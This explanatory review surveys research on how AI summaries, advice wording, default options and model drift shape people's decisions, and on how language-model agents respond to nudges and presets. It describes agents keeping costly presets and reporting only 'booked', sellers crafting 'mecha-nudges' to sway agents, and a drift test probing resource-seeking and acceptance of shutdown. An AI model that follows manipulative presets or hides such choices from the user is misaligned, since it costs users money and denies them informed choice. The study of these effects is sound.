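The researchers picked extreme changes for this experiment. In the test of four models, summaries turned a neutral or negative review positive in only about 4% of cases. If each of these raised purchases by 32 points and no other summary had an effect, the average rise across all summaries would be 0.04 × 32, or about 1.3 points. The more common change from positive to neutral might reduce purchases, but the experiment didn't test it.

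Positively slanted AI summaries can also leave people disappointed. *AI hotel review summaries may make booking easier* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports on a study of Ctrip, a Chinese travel site, where hotel ratings fell and became more varied after AI summaries of reviews appeared. Something else that changed at the same time might have caused this, but in a separate randomized experiment, positively slanted summaries raised travelers' expectations, which could explain the lower ratings.

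AI summaries seem to make news calmer in tone. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) examined 41,331 summaries that three AI browsers wrote of articles from 15 outlets across the political spectrum. The summaries had less political bias than the articles and expressed less negativity, anger and fear. The articles supported about 83% of the summaries' sentences, and most of the rest were imprecisely worded or added context that tended to be true.

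That is probably an improvement for readers who want the facts without the sensationalism. But if an article uses angry language because a company poisoned a river, a calm summary may leave readers less alarmed than they should be. A count of emotional language might not show whether a summary removed bias or warranted alarm.

### How the user's wording changes the advice

A model's advice can also depend on how the user frames the question. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and education, and legal or consumer rights. In each, someone considers a serious step, such as starting a treatment or making an investment, with a 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% chance of a good outcome. One version gives the chance of success, such as an "80% chance of success", and another gives the matching chance of failure, a "20%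 chance of not succeeding". Seven models answered yes, no or uncertain.

The recommendation differed between the success and failure versions in 2,153 of 6,644 matched sets (32.4%). It reversed between "yes" and "no" in only 0.63% of the sets, and all the other changes were to or from "uncertain". From the success version to the failure version, the recommendation changed from "uncertain" to "no" in 1,301 sets and from "yes" to "uncertain" in another 681. Together, these two shifts toward more discouraging advice made up 92% of the changes.

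Three people also rated 140 pairs of answers without knowing which wording had produced them. On a five-point scale, they rated the answers to the failure versions higher for how risky they made the step seem (3.51 versus 3.24) and for how directive they were (3.55 versus 3.23). The differences are modest. The raters also weren't making the decisions themselves, so the study doesn't show what users would do with the advice.

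A model's advice might reasonably depend on how a question is worded. Someone who writes that a lawsuit has a "60% chance of not succeeding" may be more afraid of losing than someone who writes that it has a 40% chance of success, and a good adviser would take that fear into account. But the user may have copied the phrase from her lawyer's letter. If her wording suggests that she is worried, the model's reply could include a question to check.

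Chandramouli and Gernand gave six models problems closer to the original disease problem. Each of the four scenarios put 600 people, 600 machines, 600 hectares or $600,000 at risk and offered a safe option and a gamble. Every scenario appeared in both gain and loss wording. Before choosing, a model could read a limited number of information cards on topics such as cost, timing and side effects. The last three columns give the gap between the two wordings in percentage points.

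| Model | Safe choices, gain wording, no cards | Safe choices, loss wording, no cards | Gap, no cards | Gap, 2 cards | Gap, 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 44 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 2 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 36 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 15 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 17 | 7 |

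More information usually reduced the gap, though GPT-4o-mini had a larger gap with four cards than with none. This doesn't prove that information counteracts framing, because most of the cards counted against the gamble and so favored the safer option under either wording. The format of the prompt also changed when cards were added.

The researchers also gave the scenarios to 198 students, who could decide how many cards to open. When students opened at most one card, they chose the safe option 19 points more often in the gain scenarios than in the loss scenarios. When they opened more, there was no clear difference. But students who open more cards may be more careful to begin with, and all the students saw the gain scenarios first, so the extra cards may not explain why the results differed.

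All six models in this study are old, and the researchers had them answer directly, without a reasoning step. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compared 20 models and, according to Chandramouli and Gernand, found that wording affected conversational models but not reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Yet two reasoning models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, changed their recommendation in about a third of cases in the study by Zhang and colleagues. This may be because a model can calculate that a gamble and a safe option save the same number of people on average, but no such calculation can settle whether a user should sue.

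The effect doesn't always go in the same direction, either. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested a decision model called Jev on a choice between a safe option and a gamble. Loss wording raised the probability Jev assigned to the gamble by an average of 34 points in the original task, but lowered it by 11 points in an edited version. Jev still almost always chose the safe option, so someone who saw only its choices would have missed most of the effect.

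A user can also slant a question by describing the situation in terms of certain values. In *Framing Matters* (2026), Hwang, Kim and colleagues rewrote moral, medical, legal and personal dilemmas to favor the option that a model had originally rejected. For three small open models, this changed 36% to 47% of decisions on average. But paraphrases with no slant changed 18% to 22%, so about half of the effect may come from rewording of any kind.

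Hwang and colleagues say their versions preserve the facts, but that is debatable. In one example, a post with "harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate". A reader who saw only one description couldn't have guessed the other. This is at least emphasis framing, and a model that responds differently to the two versions may be responding to a real difference between them.

### A chatbot that argues from one set of values

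*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a chatbot can change people's minds by connecting accurate facts to particular values. In the study, 336 Americans rated how much the government should spend on defense, from 1 (substantially less) to 8 (substantially more), before and after a conversation with a chatbot. One chatbot argued for less spending, appealing to lower deficits and to needs such as education and health care. Another argued for more, saying that a strong defense supports a stable economy. A third was instructed to stay neutral.

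Support for defense spending rose by 0.18 points on average after the chatbot that favored more spending and fell by 0.25 after the neutral one, a statistically significant difference of 0.43 points (d is about 0.39). Support fell by 0.44 points after the chatbot that favored less spending, which was not significantly different from the fall after the neutral one.

The experiment can't separate the effect of framing from that of persuasion, though the paper presents its result as the effect of framing alone. Each slanted chatbot had instructions to "persuasively convince the user", while the neutral one had instructions to avoid persuading anyone. A fairer test would have all the chatbots try equally hard to persuade, or not try at all, and change only the values they appeal to. More than a third of the 514 recruits also didn't complete the study, which may have made the groups less comparable.

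Wise and colleagues also report a backfire effect, in which people move away from the position a chatbot argues for. Of the 35 conservatives who talked to the chatbot that favored less spending, 12 wanted more spending afterward. However, so did 9 of the 35 conservatives who talked to the neutral chatbot, and a difference of three people could easily be due to chance.

The evidence of backfire among liberals is weaker still. The paper says that over half of them resisted the chatbot that favored more spending, but 52% simply kept their original rating and only 11% lowered it. The other 37% raised it. After the neutral chatbot, 13% lowered their rating and 13% raised it. The chatbot that favored more spending therefore seems to have persuaded a fair number of liberals and driven away few, if any. This fits earlier research, cited in the paper, that found factual corrections rarely backfire.

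### Slanted history without an attempt to persuade

People who ask about history usually want information rather than an argument. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work, and a 1968 student campaign that led to the creation of ethnic studies departments.

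Participants read summaries either from Wikipedia or in one of three versions written by GPT-4o. For the default version, the researchers told the model only to act as a historian and teacher. For the liberal and conservative versions, they gave it political opinions drawn from survey data. All the AI summaries were factually accurate. Participants then gave their views on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

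| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The default summaries had about half the effect of the deliberately liberal ones. A shift of 0.1 is small, equivalent to one reader in ten moving one step to the left, but it occurred even though nobody had asked for a slant. In a further analysis, Shu and colleagues found that GPT-4o also tended to frame a wide range of similar events in a liberal way, even without the instruction to act as a historian.

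The liberal summaries moved liberals, moderates and conservatives by similar amounts, while the conservative summaries had a significant effect only on conservatives. The researchers suggest this may be because the conservative instructions clashed with the model's own leaning and produced less effective text.

The result for the default summaries is less certain than the overall average suggests. When Shu and colleagues analysed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, the default summaries had no significant effect on any group. Small effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, but a further statistical analysis found moderate evidence of no effect. The study also covers only two events and one model, which is now old.

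### Starting opinions and later evidence

Framing may affect people's initial opinions more than how they respond to evidence. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in the United Kingdom how far they agreed with statements on universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. Half of the participants saw each statement in a negated form. All participants then read three Reddit comments on the topic and gave their opinion again.

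On shootouts and weight-loss drugs, people reported more support when the statement was worded in favor. The wording made no significant difference on basic income. On every topic, people changed their minds by about the same amount after reading the comments, with no significant difference between wordings. On basic income, for example, support fell by 0.43 points under one wording and 0.36 under the other.

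The comments still didn't undo the effect of the framing. If the wording makes two people start half a point apart, and the same evidence moves both by the same amount, they end up half a point apart.

But the starting difference may reflect how people answer surveys rather than what they believe. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a survey gives them, so they would seem to support weight-loss drugs under one wording and oppose them under the other. The participants also read Reddit comments, not AI answers, and the framing was one sentence that contained no new facts.

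AI summaries with more content seem to move opinions. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, 2,004 people saw mock search pages on four public issues, some with AI summaries that took opposing angles. Compared with people who saw no summary, those who saw one moved toward its side in their attitudes, intentions to act and support for policies. Placing the summary at the top of the page rather than in the middle increased its effect on attitudes, but not on intentions or support for policies.

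Pohl and colleagues also had language models simulate each participant, and some models showed framing effects that the real people didn't. In Gemini 3 Flash's simulations, support for basic income fell by 0.54 points after the comments among people who had read the statement in favor of it, but by only 0.05 among those who had read the opposing statement. Researchers therefore can't rely on simulated participants to learn how framing affects people.

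### Whether any framing is neutral

For equivalent framings, a chatbot can come close to neutrality by saying both how many people will have an outcome and how many won't. It could tell the woman with high blood pressure that, of 100 people like her, 8 will have a heart attack or stroke within ten years without the drug and 92 won't, while with the drug 6 will and 94 won't. From these numbers she can work out every other way of stating the benefit. The framing still isn't completely neutral, because the chatbot has to put one outcome first.

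Showing a user both wordings doesn't guarantee that she will have a settled preference. At least half of the people in the disease problem would have chosen differently under the other wording, so neither choice can simply count as what they really wanted. Seeing both wordings might make them notice the conflict and think it through, or it might leave them undecided.

Emphasis is a harder problem because every summary leaves something out. In the peer review of the study by Alessa and colleagues, a reviewer said that highlighting some parts of a text, or slightly changing its tone, can be reasonable editorial judgment, and that the study didn't compare the models with human summarizers. The researchers replied that the summary of a product review should keep the writer's judgment and that all parts of an interview are equally valid. The academic who oversaw the review agreed about product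 reviews but not about interviews, arguing that there would be no point in summarizing if every part mattered equally.

Readers can check a summary of a product review against what the reviewer thought of the product, but they have no such standard for a history of a strike. Shu and colleagues compared GPT-4o with Wikipedia, but a difference between the two doesn't show which one is slanted, or whether both are.

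Even researchers struggle to write a neutral version. Zhang and colleagues tested a "neutral" wording, but it still named the good outcome, so they gave comparisons with it less weight. In the experiment on defense spending, people's support fell slightly after they talked to the neutral chatbot, though that could be chance.

Some framings are better than others. "The risk falls from 2% to 1%" is better than "the risk is halved" because a reader can derive the second statement from the first, but not the reverse. A chatbot that gives benefits as relative figures and side effects as absolute ones treats the two unequally, and anyone can see this without knowing what a perfectly neutral answer would look like.

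Even if an AI system can't be neutral, users could reasonably expect it to give the starting risk when it describes a risk, and to use the same kind of figure for benefits and harms. When it summarizes one person's opinion, it should keep that person's verdict. If the provider has told it to argue for one side, it should say so.

An AI's advice also shouldn't depend on whether the user mentions the chance of success or the chance of failure. This consistency is easy to test and at least partly achievable. In a smaller test with three models and more conversational questions, Zhang and colleagues found that converting the probability to a standard form cut the share of recommendations that changed with the framing from 34.2% to 6.7%.

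On contested subjects, a system could also mention what people on another side would emphasize. That makes answers longer, and users may skip the extra text. Someone must also decide which other sides to mention. A clinical guideline lists most of the alternatives to a blood-pressure drug, but historians of a strike may disagree even about which viewpoints belong in a short account.

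## How default answers and suggestions shape choices

When a user asks a chatbot for a dinner recipe, it usually gives one recipe, in one country's units, for an assumed number of people. Those choices stand unless the user asks for something else. Psychologists studied such defaults long before chatbots existed, mostly on forms with one option already selected.

### Why people keep a default

A form can ask people to tick a box if they want to be organ donors, or to tick it if they don't. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) reports that sign-up rates are above 90% in countries that count people as donors unless they object, and far lower in countries where people must sign up. Experiments are better evidence of the default's effect because countries also differ in other ways. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, 2021) describes an experiment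 in which 82% of participants chose to donate when donating was the default, 42% when not donating was the default, and 79% when there was no default and they had to choose. Compared with having no default, making donation the default raised the rate by 3 percentage points, and making non-donation the default lowered it by 37. Most participants were willing to donate when they had to decide, so a default could lower the rate much more than it could raise it.

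Jachimowicz and colleagues draw on a theory that gives three reasons why people keep a default. Keeping it takes less effort than comparing the options and switching. People may also read the default as advice, assuming that whoever set it chose sensibly. And the default can become the reference point for judging the alternatives. If a new job comes with a pension plan, leaving the plan feels like a loss, and people tend to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. In a study that White cites, 86% of new employees joined a retirement plan when enrollment was the default and 50% when it wasn't.

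To find out which reasons for sticking with defaults matter most, Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained coders rate earlier experiments. Defaults had larger effects when they looked like a recommendation or the status quo. The effort needed to opt out made no detectable difference, but few of the experiments varied it much. Real institutions do vary it. For example, Chile once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, but later required a notarized statement.

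### How large the effect is

Across 58 sets of results from 73,675 people, Jachimowicz and colleagues found that making an option the default raised its uptake by an average of 0.68 standard deviations, compared with making people opt in. For yes-or-no choices, uptake rose by about 27 percentage points. By comparison, they cite an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations for framing on risky choices. The effect of defaults varied widely. Of the 58 sets, 46 showed a significant effect in the expected direction, ten showed no significant effect, and in two people chose the option less often when it was the default.

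A larger review, *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021), covered nudges of all kinds. A nudge steers people by changing how options are presented, without removing any option or changing its price much. The average effect was 0.45, later corrected to 0.43. Defaults had the largest average effect of the nine techniques compared, at 0.62.

Such averages are too high if researchers publish the experiments that worked but not the ones that failed. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalyzed the same data with statistical models that estimate how many failures are missing. The average for all nudges fell from 0.43 to 0.04. For the group of techniques that includes defaults, it fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.43, and the evidence was inconclusive on whether there was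 any average effect. The paper gives no separate figure for defaults.

The effect of defaults may be larger than that group average suggests. In *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) also got averages near zero for nudges as a whole, but they name defaults as an exception. One of their methods, trim and fill, adds the studies that seem to be missing when published results are lopsided. It cut the average effect of nudges to 0.08. When Jachimowicz and colleagues used it on defaults, the average rose from 0.68 to 0.80, because the studies that seemed to be missing had large effects. They advise caution, since tests for publication bias can mislead when effects vary this much.

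The near-zero averages also depend on the corrections' assumption that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. If that curve is centered near zero, about as many nudges backfire as work. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), a blog post on statistics, notes that 91% of the published effects are positive. The models therefore imply that researchers left the backfires unpublished. But the data would look the same if most nudges had tiny positive effects and a few had large ones, so the data alone can't show which explanation is right.

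According to the post, the nudges that work have an average effect of 0.26 even in the model Maier and colleagues used. That is less reassuring than it sounds, because any bell curve centered on zero has a positive half with a positive average, and someone designing a form doesn't know in advance which half her nudge belongs to.

More data have not ended the dispute. Stehlík (2025), in *Signal vs. Noise*, describes a review that combined 14 earlier meta-analyses with about 30 million participants and again found an average effect indistinguishable from zero after correction. The effect of a default in a new setting is probably above zero but below 0.68. Ticked boxes moved users by 27 points on average, but that doesn't mean a chatbot's default will do the same.

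### Defaults in AI products

Generative AI has several kinds of default, and they differ in how hard it is to get something else.

| Default | Example | What the user must do to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| One answer in place of a list | "Lisinopril" in reply to a question about blood-pressure drugs | Know or suspect that there are others, and ask |
| The first item recommended | The hotel at the top of a list of five | Read on and compare |
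| Suggested next words | An email program that completes a sentence | Ignore the suggestion and keep typing |
| Assumed country, language or values | English rules on benefits for a reader in Scotland | Notice the assumption and correct it |
| The provider's settings | Web search on or off, the usual tone, hidden instructions | Find the setting, if there is one |

An AI summary that appears unasked above search results or beside a quiz question is also a default, because the user has to ignore it to rely on anything else.

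A form usually shows the alternatives to its default, but a chatbot's answer often leaves them out, as the blood-pressure answer did by naming only one drug. That answer also explicitly recommended the drug, whereas a form's default is only an implied recommendation. If people keep defaults largely because they take them as advice, a chatbot's single answer should strongly influence users, especially those who trust the chatbot.

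A draft can work as a reference point too. Someone who asks a chatbot for a letter of complaint and gets a mild one will probably edit that draft, and may end up with a milder letter than she would have written from scratch. She could ask for an angrier version in a few words, so effort is a weak explanation for why the letter stays mild.

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by Google researchers, lists default rules among the ways AI can persuade people. It also lists omission and anchoring, in which a first number pulls later judgments toward it. For example, a chatbot sets an anchor when it says most people spend $1,000 on a mattress. If it names only one mattress, it sets a default and omits the alternatives.

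They separate rational persuasion, which gives people relevant facts and sound reasons, from manipulation. They call an output manipulative if it is likely to influence someone by exploiting mental shortcuts or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to damage the person's decision-making. This definition depends on how the output is likely to influence people, so it can cover a default that nobody planned. Some philosophers use a narrower definition that counts only intentional influence as manipulation.

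Most defaults would not meet it, especially those that come with a reason and some alternatives. The bare name "lisinopril" comes closer, because it gives the woman no basis for deciding except her trust in the chatbot. El-Sayed and colleagues admit that the distinction is hard to make in practice, since most real attempts to persuade mix reasons with pressure.

### Writing assistants that favor one side

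Writing assistants can suggest the next words while a person is still working out what to say. In Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues' *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), 1,506 people wrote a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a language-model writing assistant that the researchers had set up to argue either that social media is good for society or that it is bad. All participants then answered a survey about their attitudes to social media, and 500 other people judged the opinions in the posts.

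The side the assistant favored affected both the posts and the survey answers. The posts alone would be weak evidence of what people believed, because accepting a suggested sentence saves typing, and people leave in phrases they only half agree with. The survey had no suggestions, so a shift in its answers is better evidence that the assistant changed what people thought, at least temporarily.

People may have changed their minds because they found the arguments in the suggestions convincing, as they might have in a newspaper column. Or they may have inferred their opinions from what they had just written under their own names, which is particular to writing tools. A reader can stop reading a column she disagrees with, but a writer who has accepted three sentences in favor of social media would have to restart her half-finished post to change sides.

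The experiment used a deliberately slanted assistant, so it is better evidence of what a biased product could do than of what ordinary autocomplete does. An ordinary product could still be slanted without anyone intending it, as GPT-4o's default accounts of the Seattle strike were.

There is little sign that telling people about the slant would be enough to protect them. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review, reports that people's susceptibility to nudges in general depends on whether they already wanted the option, but not on whether the nudge is disclosed or whether they decide quickly or carefully. Fisher and colleagues likewise found no sign that recognizing a chatbot's political slant protected people from it, though their sample was small. A user with a firm view of social media may therefore be safer than one who has only read a warning. Undecided users would not have that protection,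 and they are also the most likely to welcome a suggestion.

### Shopping through an assistant

Defaults may matter more in shopping than elsewhere. Jachimowicz and colleagues found that they had larger effects on consumer purchases than on other decisions, and smaller effects on environmental choices. They speculate that people hold their preferences between products less firmly. Few shoppers have a settled preference between two brands of pasta, so they have little reason to reject the one an assistant names first. A provider that earns money from sellers has a motive to let its assistant steer purchases this way.

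Some assistants now also make purchases. *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* (Owens and Law, 2026) describes how Google introduced a shopping hub called Universal Cart in May 2026, along with updates to a protocol that lets AI agents complete purchases by themselves. An agent is a model that can act, for example by clicking through a website. When an agent makes the purchase, the shop sets the default and the agent keeps or changes it.

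*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) tested 3,600 AI agents in a mock online grocery, where they shopped for a meal with friends. The agents ran on six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each agent chose between two products in each of six categories, such as tomatoes or coffee. For a third of the agents, the shop had already selected one product in each pair. The researchers varied which one, so that agents would choose the preselected product 50% of the time if the default had no effect.

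The agents kept the preselected product about 92% of the time with reasoning switched off and 86% with reasoning set to high. When the default moved to a product from its rival, that product's share rose on average by 84 points without reasoning (from 8% to 92%) and by 72 points with high reasoning (from 14% to 86%). These increases, rather than the 92% and 86%, are the figures comparable with the 27 points for people, which is the gap between making an option the default and making people opt in.

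This doesn't show that the agents are three times as gullible as people, because their instructions were to pick the "preferred product" in each category and included nothing about price, taste or diet. If the user has no known preference, keeping the shop's selection does her no harm that the agent could know about. Many people would also keep the shop's selection when choosing between two similar cartons of milk.

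Models also differed widely in how often they kept the default. Gemini 3.5 Flash kept it 84% of the time with reasoning off, but with reasoning on it did so only 48% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Smaller models kept the default more often than larger ones.

Another third of the agents saw one product labelled as having the highest customer satisfaction in its category. They chose that product about 96% of the time without reasoning and 98% with reasoning. Halimeh and colleagues conclude that reasoning changes what sways an agent but does not stop it from being swayed. But a satisfaction rating, unlike a ticked box, is evidence about the product, and a careful shopper who trusted the rating would follow it too. The agents, however, had no way to check whether the label was true.

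Sellers have good reason to exploit AI agents' sensitivity to how choices are presented. In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Frey and Ethayarajh use "mecha-nudge" for a subtle change in presentation that sways AI agents without making the choice materially worse for people. They look for such changes, which a human shopper might never notice, in more than six million product listings on the online marketplace Etsy. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should test how agents choose as well as whether they complete the task. This seems right for any agent that can make purchases.

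### Following a default when it pays and when it doesn't

A default is worth following if it is good, which researchers can test in a game with points but not in a mock shop with no stated preferences. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) uses such a game, which earlier researchers designed for people. Players choose among baskets that hold different numbers of prizes, and each kind of prize is worth a stated number of points. The numbers in the baskets are hidden, and players lose 2 points for each one they reveal. In some rounds, the game first offers the basket with the most prizes in total as a default.

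People ended up with that basket 51% of the time when it wasn't marked as the default and 88% of the time when it was. GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3 Haiku accepted the default every time. In this case they were right to, because accepting at once let them avoid losing points by looking. They averaged about 180 points, compared with 175 for people and a best possible score of about 184.

Suggestions did more damage. In other rounds, the game recommended a randomly chosen basket and revealed its largest number. People took the suggestion 37% of the time, while the models took it between 62% and 99% of the time. Without a suggestion, GPT-4o matched people's score of 171 points. With an early suggestion, people scored 172 and no model scored above 159. Asking the models to reason step by step didn't solve the problem.

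Those models are now old. The abstract of the published version, Cherep's *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (2026), reports that recent reasoning models can come closer to human levels of sensitivity in some setups, but they do so inconsistently and use a lot of computing power.

The wording around a default matters as well. Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, tested seven models on two games for groups of four. In one, each player takes between 0 and 30 tokens from a shared pool. If the group takes X tokens in total, each token is worth

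2.3 − 0.025X

so tokens lose value as players take more, and at 92 they are worthless. The group earns most if everyone takes 11 or 12, but selfish players who expect the same of each other will take about 18. In the other game, each player contributes between 0 and 30 tokens to a joint project that needs 60. If the group falls short, the contributions are lost.

The researchers filled in a number for the model, added one of four sentences about it, and recorded the probability the model gave each possible answer. The pull of a default is the probability of that number when it is filled in, minus its probability when nothing is. For example, if a model picks 26 with 5% probability when nothing is filled in and 75% when 26 is, the pull is 70 percentage points. The table shows the average pull, and 26 stands for whatever number the researchers filled in.

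| Sentence about the default | Shared pool | Joint project |
|---|---|---|
| "This value is pre-selected for you; you can change it if you want." | 53 | 41 |
| "The value 26 has been pre-filled; you may keep it or choose another." | 70 | 43 |
| "A value of 26 is shown by default; select whatever number you prefer." | 42 | 15 |
| "The system suggests 26; choose your preferred number." | 70 | 32 |

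All four sentences leave the model free to choose, but the third influenced choices least in both games. Individual models' choices shifted much more than the averages. In the shared-pool game, Llama 3.3 chose 18 with 99% probability when the prompt suggested it, but with zero probability when the prompt showed 18 "by default" and said the model could select whatever it preferred.

The default of 26 shows the effect most clearly, because players have no reason within the game to choose it. If all four players took 26, the total would be 104 and the tokens would be worthless. GPT-5.1 still chose it with a probability of at least 92% under every wording. For Qwen3.5-9B, the probability was 27% under the first wording, 90% under the second and zero under the third.

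Effort can't explain these results, since writing "26" is no more work for a model than writing "18". Implied advice could explain why "the system suggests" had a strong effect in the shared-pool game, but in the joint project that sentence had less effect than the plain "pre-selected". The set-up may also have contributed, because each sentence followed a line such as "Your extraction this round: 26", which a model could easily read as a decision already made. Montero-Porras and colleagues leave the cause open.

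They conclude that wording matters more than which model is answering, which goes further than their data. In the joint project, GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4 31B barely responded to the default under any wording, while Llama 3.3 followed it almost completely under the first wording. Results generally varied more across models and default values within a single wording than the averages varied between wordings. It is safer to conclude that the default's effect depends on both the model and the wording. The findings are also limited because the models had reasoning switched off and made only one decision per game.

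### When an agent fills in a form

Suppose the woman with high blood pressure asks an agent to book a flight. The airline's form has travel insurance, marketing emails and the most expensive baggage option already selected. If she filled in the form herself, she would at least have a chance to notice these choices before paying. The agent leaves them selected and reports only that the flight is booked.

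She may then never learn that there was a choice to make. If she does notice the insurance, she already has it and cancelling it takes effort, so the usual reasons people keep defaults now apply to her too. Some presets are harmless or helpful, such as the right country code for her phone. The agent has to tell these apart from the ones that cost her money or give away her data.

Telling the agent that she wants the cheapest fare and no extras could make a difference, because it would give the agent a reason to clear the boxes. The agents in the mock grocery had no such reason. But the models in the basket game had a clear goal and still took poor suggestions far more often than people did.

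The airline also writes the sentence beside each box, and it can test many versions to see which ones agents accept. A developer that has checked its agent on one form can't assume it will behave the same way on the next, which might say "suggested" instead of "pre-selected". A sentence that works on one agent could affect every customer who uses that agent, whereas customers choosing for themselves would respond in different ways.

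A sensible rule would be for an agent to treat any preset that involves money, consent or personal data as blank, fill it in from the user's instructions, and ask the user if those don't cover it. The agent could also list the presets it kept, reporting "booked, with the insurance the airline had selected, for $38" instead of just "booked". Telling the agent that it is free to change the values may not be enough. GPT-5.1 was free to change them in the shared-pool game, under the wording that worked best on average, but it still gave the worthless 26 a probability of 97%.

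## How a system's answers change over time

People use the word "drift" for four different things, and a user can't tell them apart by reading an answer.

| What happens | Example | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| The provider replaces the model behind a name | In October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash | A new model's answers under the old name |
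| The provider keeps the model but changes its filters, instructions or servers | In July 2026, Anthropic brought back Claude Fable 5 with a new safety filter | Different answers to some questions |
| The world changes but the model's knowledge doesn't | A chatbot still names a pope who has died | The same answer, which is now false |
| Chance | A chatbot suggests two different pills on the same afternoon | Different answers, although nothing has changed |

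Both 2026 examples come from provider documents that Facchini collected. In Facchini's terms, the Google case is product drift and the Anthropic case is version drift. Only these two kinds are model drift in the sense used so far.

A model can answer the same prompt differently even when developers try to remove the randomness from its choice of words. They control that randomness with a setting called temperature. At zero, the model should always pick the most probable next word and so repeat its answer exactly, but it often doesn't. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) explains that a server processes many users' requests in one batch, and the other requests slightly alter the calculation. Successive requests may also go to different chips. If two words are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and then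 the rest of the answer.

Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent the same prompts to two small models 20 or 30 times each. The number of different answers from GPT-4o mini was 24% of the number of runs at temperature zero and 99% at a temperature of 0.7. Any change in wording counted as a different answer, so many of these answers probably meant the same thing.

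Models' answers vary less when they are forced to choose between options. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) asked models the same questions about moral dilemmas days or weeks apart. Two Claude models made the same choice about 98% and 99% of the time, but GPT-5.6 Luna did so only 86% of the time. An amount of change that is normal for one model could therefore be suspicious in another.

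### Telling a real change from noise

Suppose a tester asks a chatbot 100 questions in June and it gets 70 right. In August it gets 62 right. The standard error, which measures how much the difference between two such scores varies by chance, is

√(0.70 × 0.30/100 + 0.62 × 0.38/100) ≈ 0.067

or 6.7 percentage points. The fall of 8 points is only 1.2 standard errors. If nothing had changed, two rounds would differ by at least that much about 23% of the time. With 1,000 questions in each round and the same percentages, the fall would be 3.8 standard errors, and chance would produce it far less than once in a thousand tries.

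This calculation treats the two rounds as separate samples of questions. If the tester used the same 100 questions both times, she can learn more by looking at which answers changed. Suppose 12 did, ten from right to wrong and two from wrong to right. If the changes were due to chance alone, each would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss, and 12 tosses split at least this unevenly only about 4% of the time. If instead 40 answers changed, 24 for the worse and 16 for the better, the scores would still be 70 and 62, but 40 tosses split at least this unevenly about 27% of the time.

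A single changed answer is weak evidence that the system itself has changed. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a small check in which code that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for a database task passed every test one day and failed one the next. The researchers took this as a sign of silent changes to the provider's infrastructure, but chance could explain it just as easily.

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Jerry Kaplan combines several safeguards against such mistakes. The method measures a model's dispositions, or stable tendencies in how it behaves. Kaplan wrote 30 questions on whether a model seeks more resources or influence than its task needs, and 30 on whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each question came in six paraphrases, but because a model tends to answer paraphrases alike, Kaplan counted the 30 questions in each set, not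 their 180 versions, as independent evidence. A third set contained 35 harmful requests that a model should refuse.

Kaplan first measured the noise by sampling each of 40 model set-ups twice without changing anything. On the questions about resources and influence, the two samples typically differed by about 3 points. Most of the noise came from the models' randomness and little from the AI model that scored the answers, so adding questions would improve precision more than finding a better scorer.

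The smallest change that such a test will detect 80% of the time is 2.8 standard errors. For the questions about resources and influence, this minimum ranged from about 3 points for a model that nearly always gave the desired answer to about 11 points for one whose answers varied more. The tester with 100 questions can reliably detect only a fall of about 19 points, and she would need about 550 questions per round to detect a fall of 8 points. If she finds no significant change, she should say how large a change she could have missed.

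Kaplan also scored each trait separately. In a preliminary run covering seven traits, the scores for two traits changed but the overall score didn't. However, a tester who checks 20 traits separately at the usual 5% threshold should expect about one false alarm. To check for this, Kaplan wrote new questions for the two traits and tested them again.

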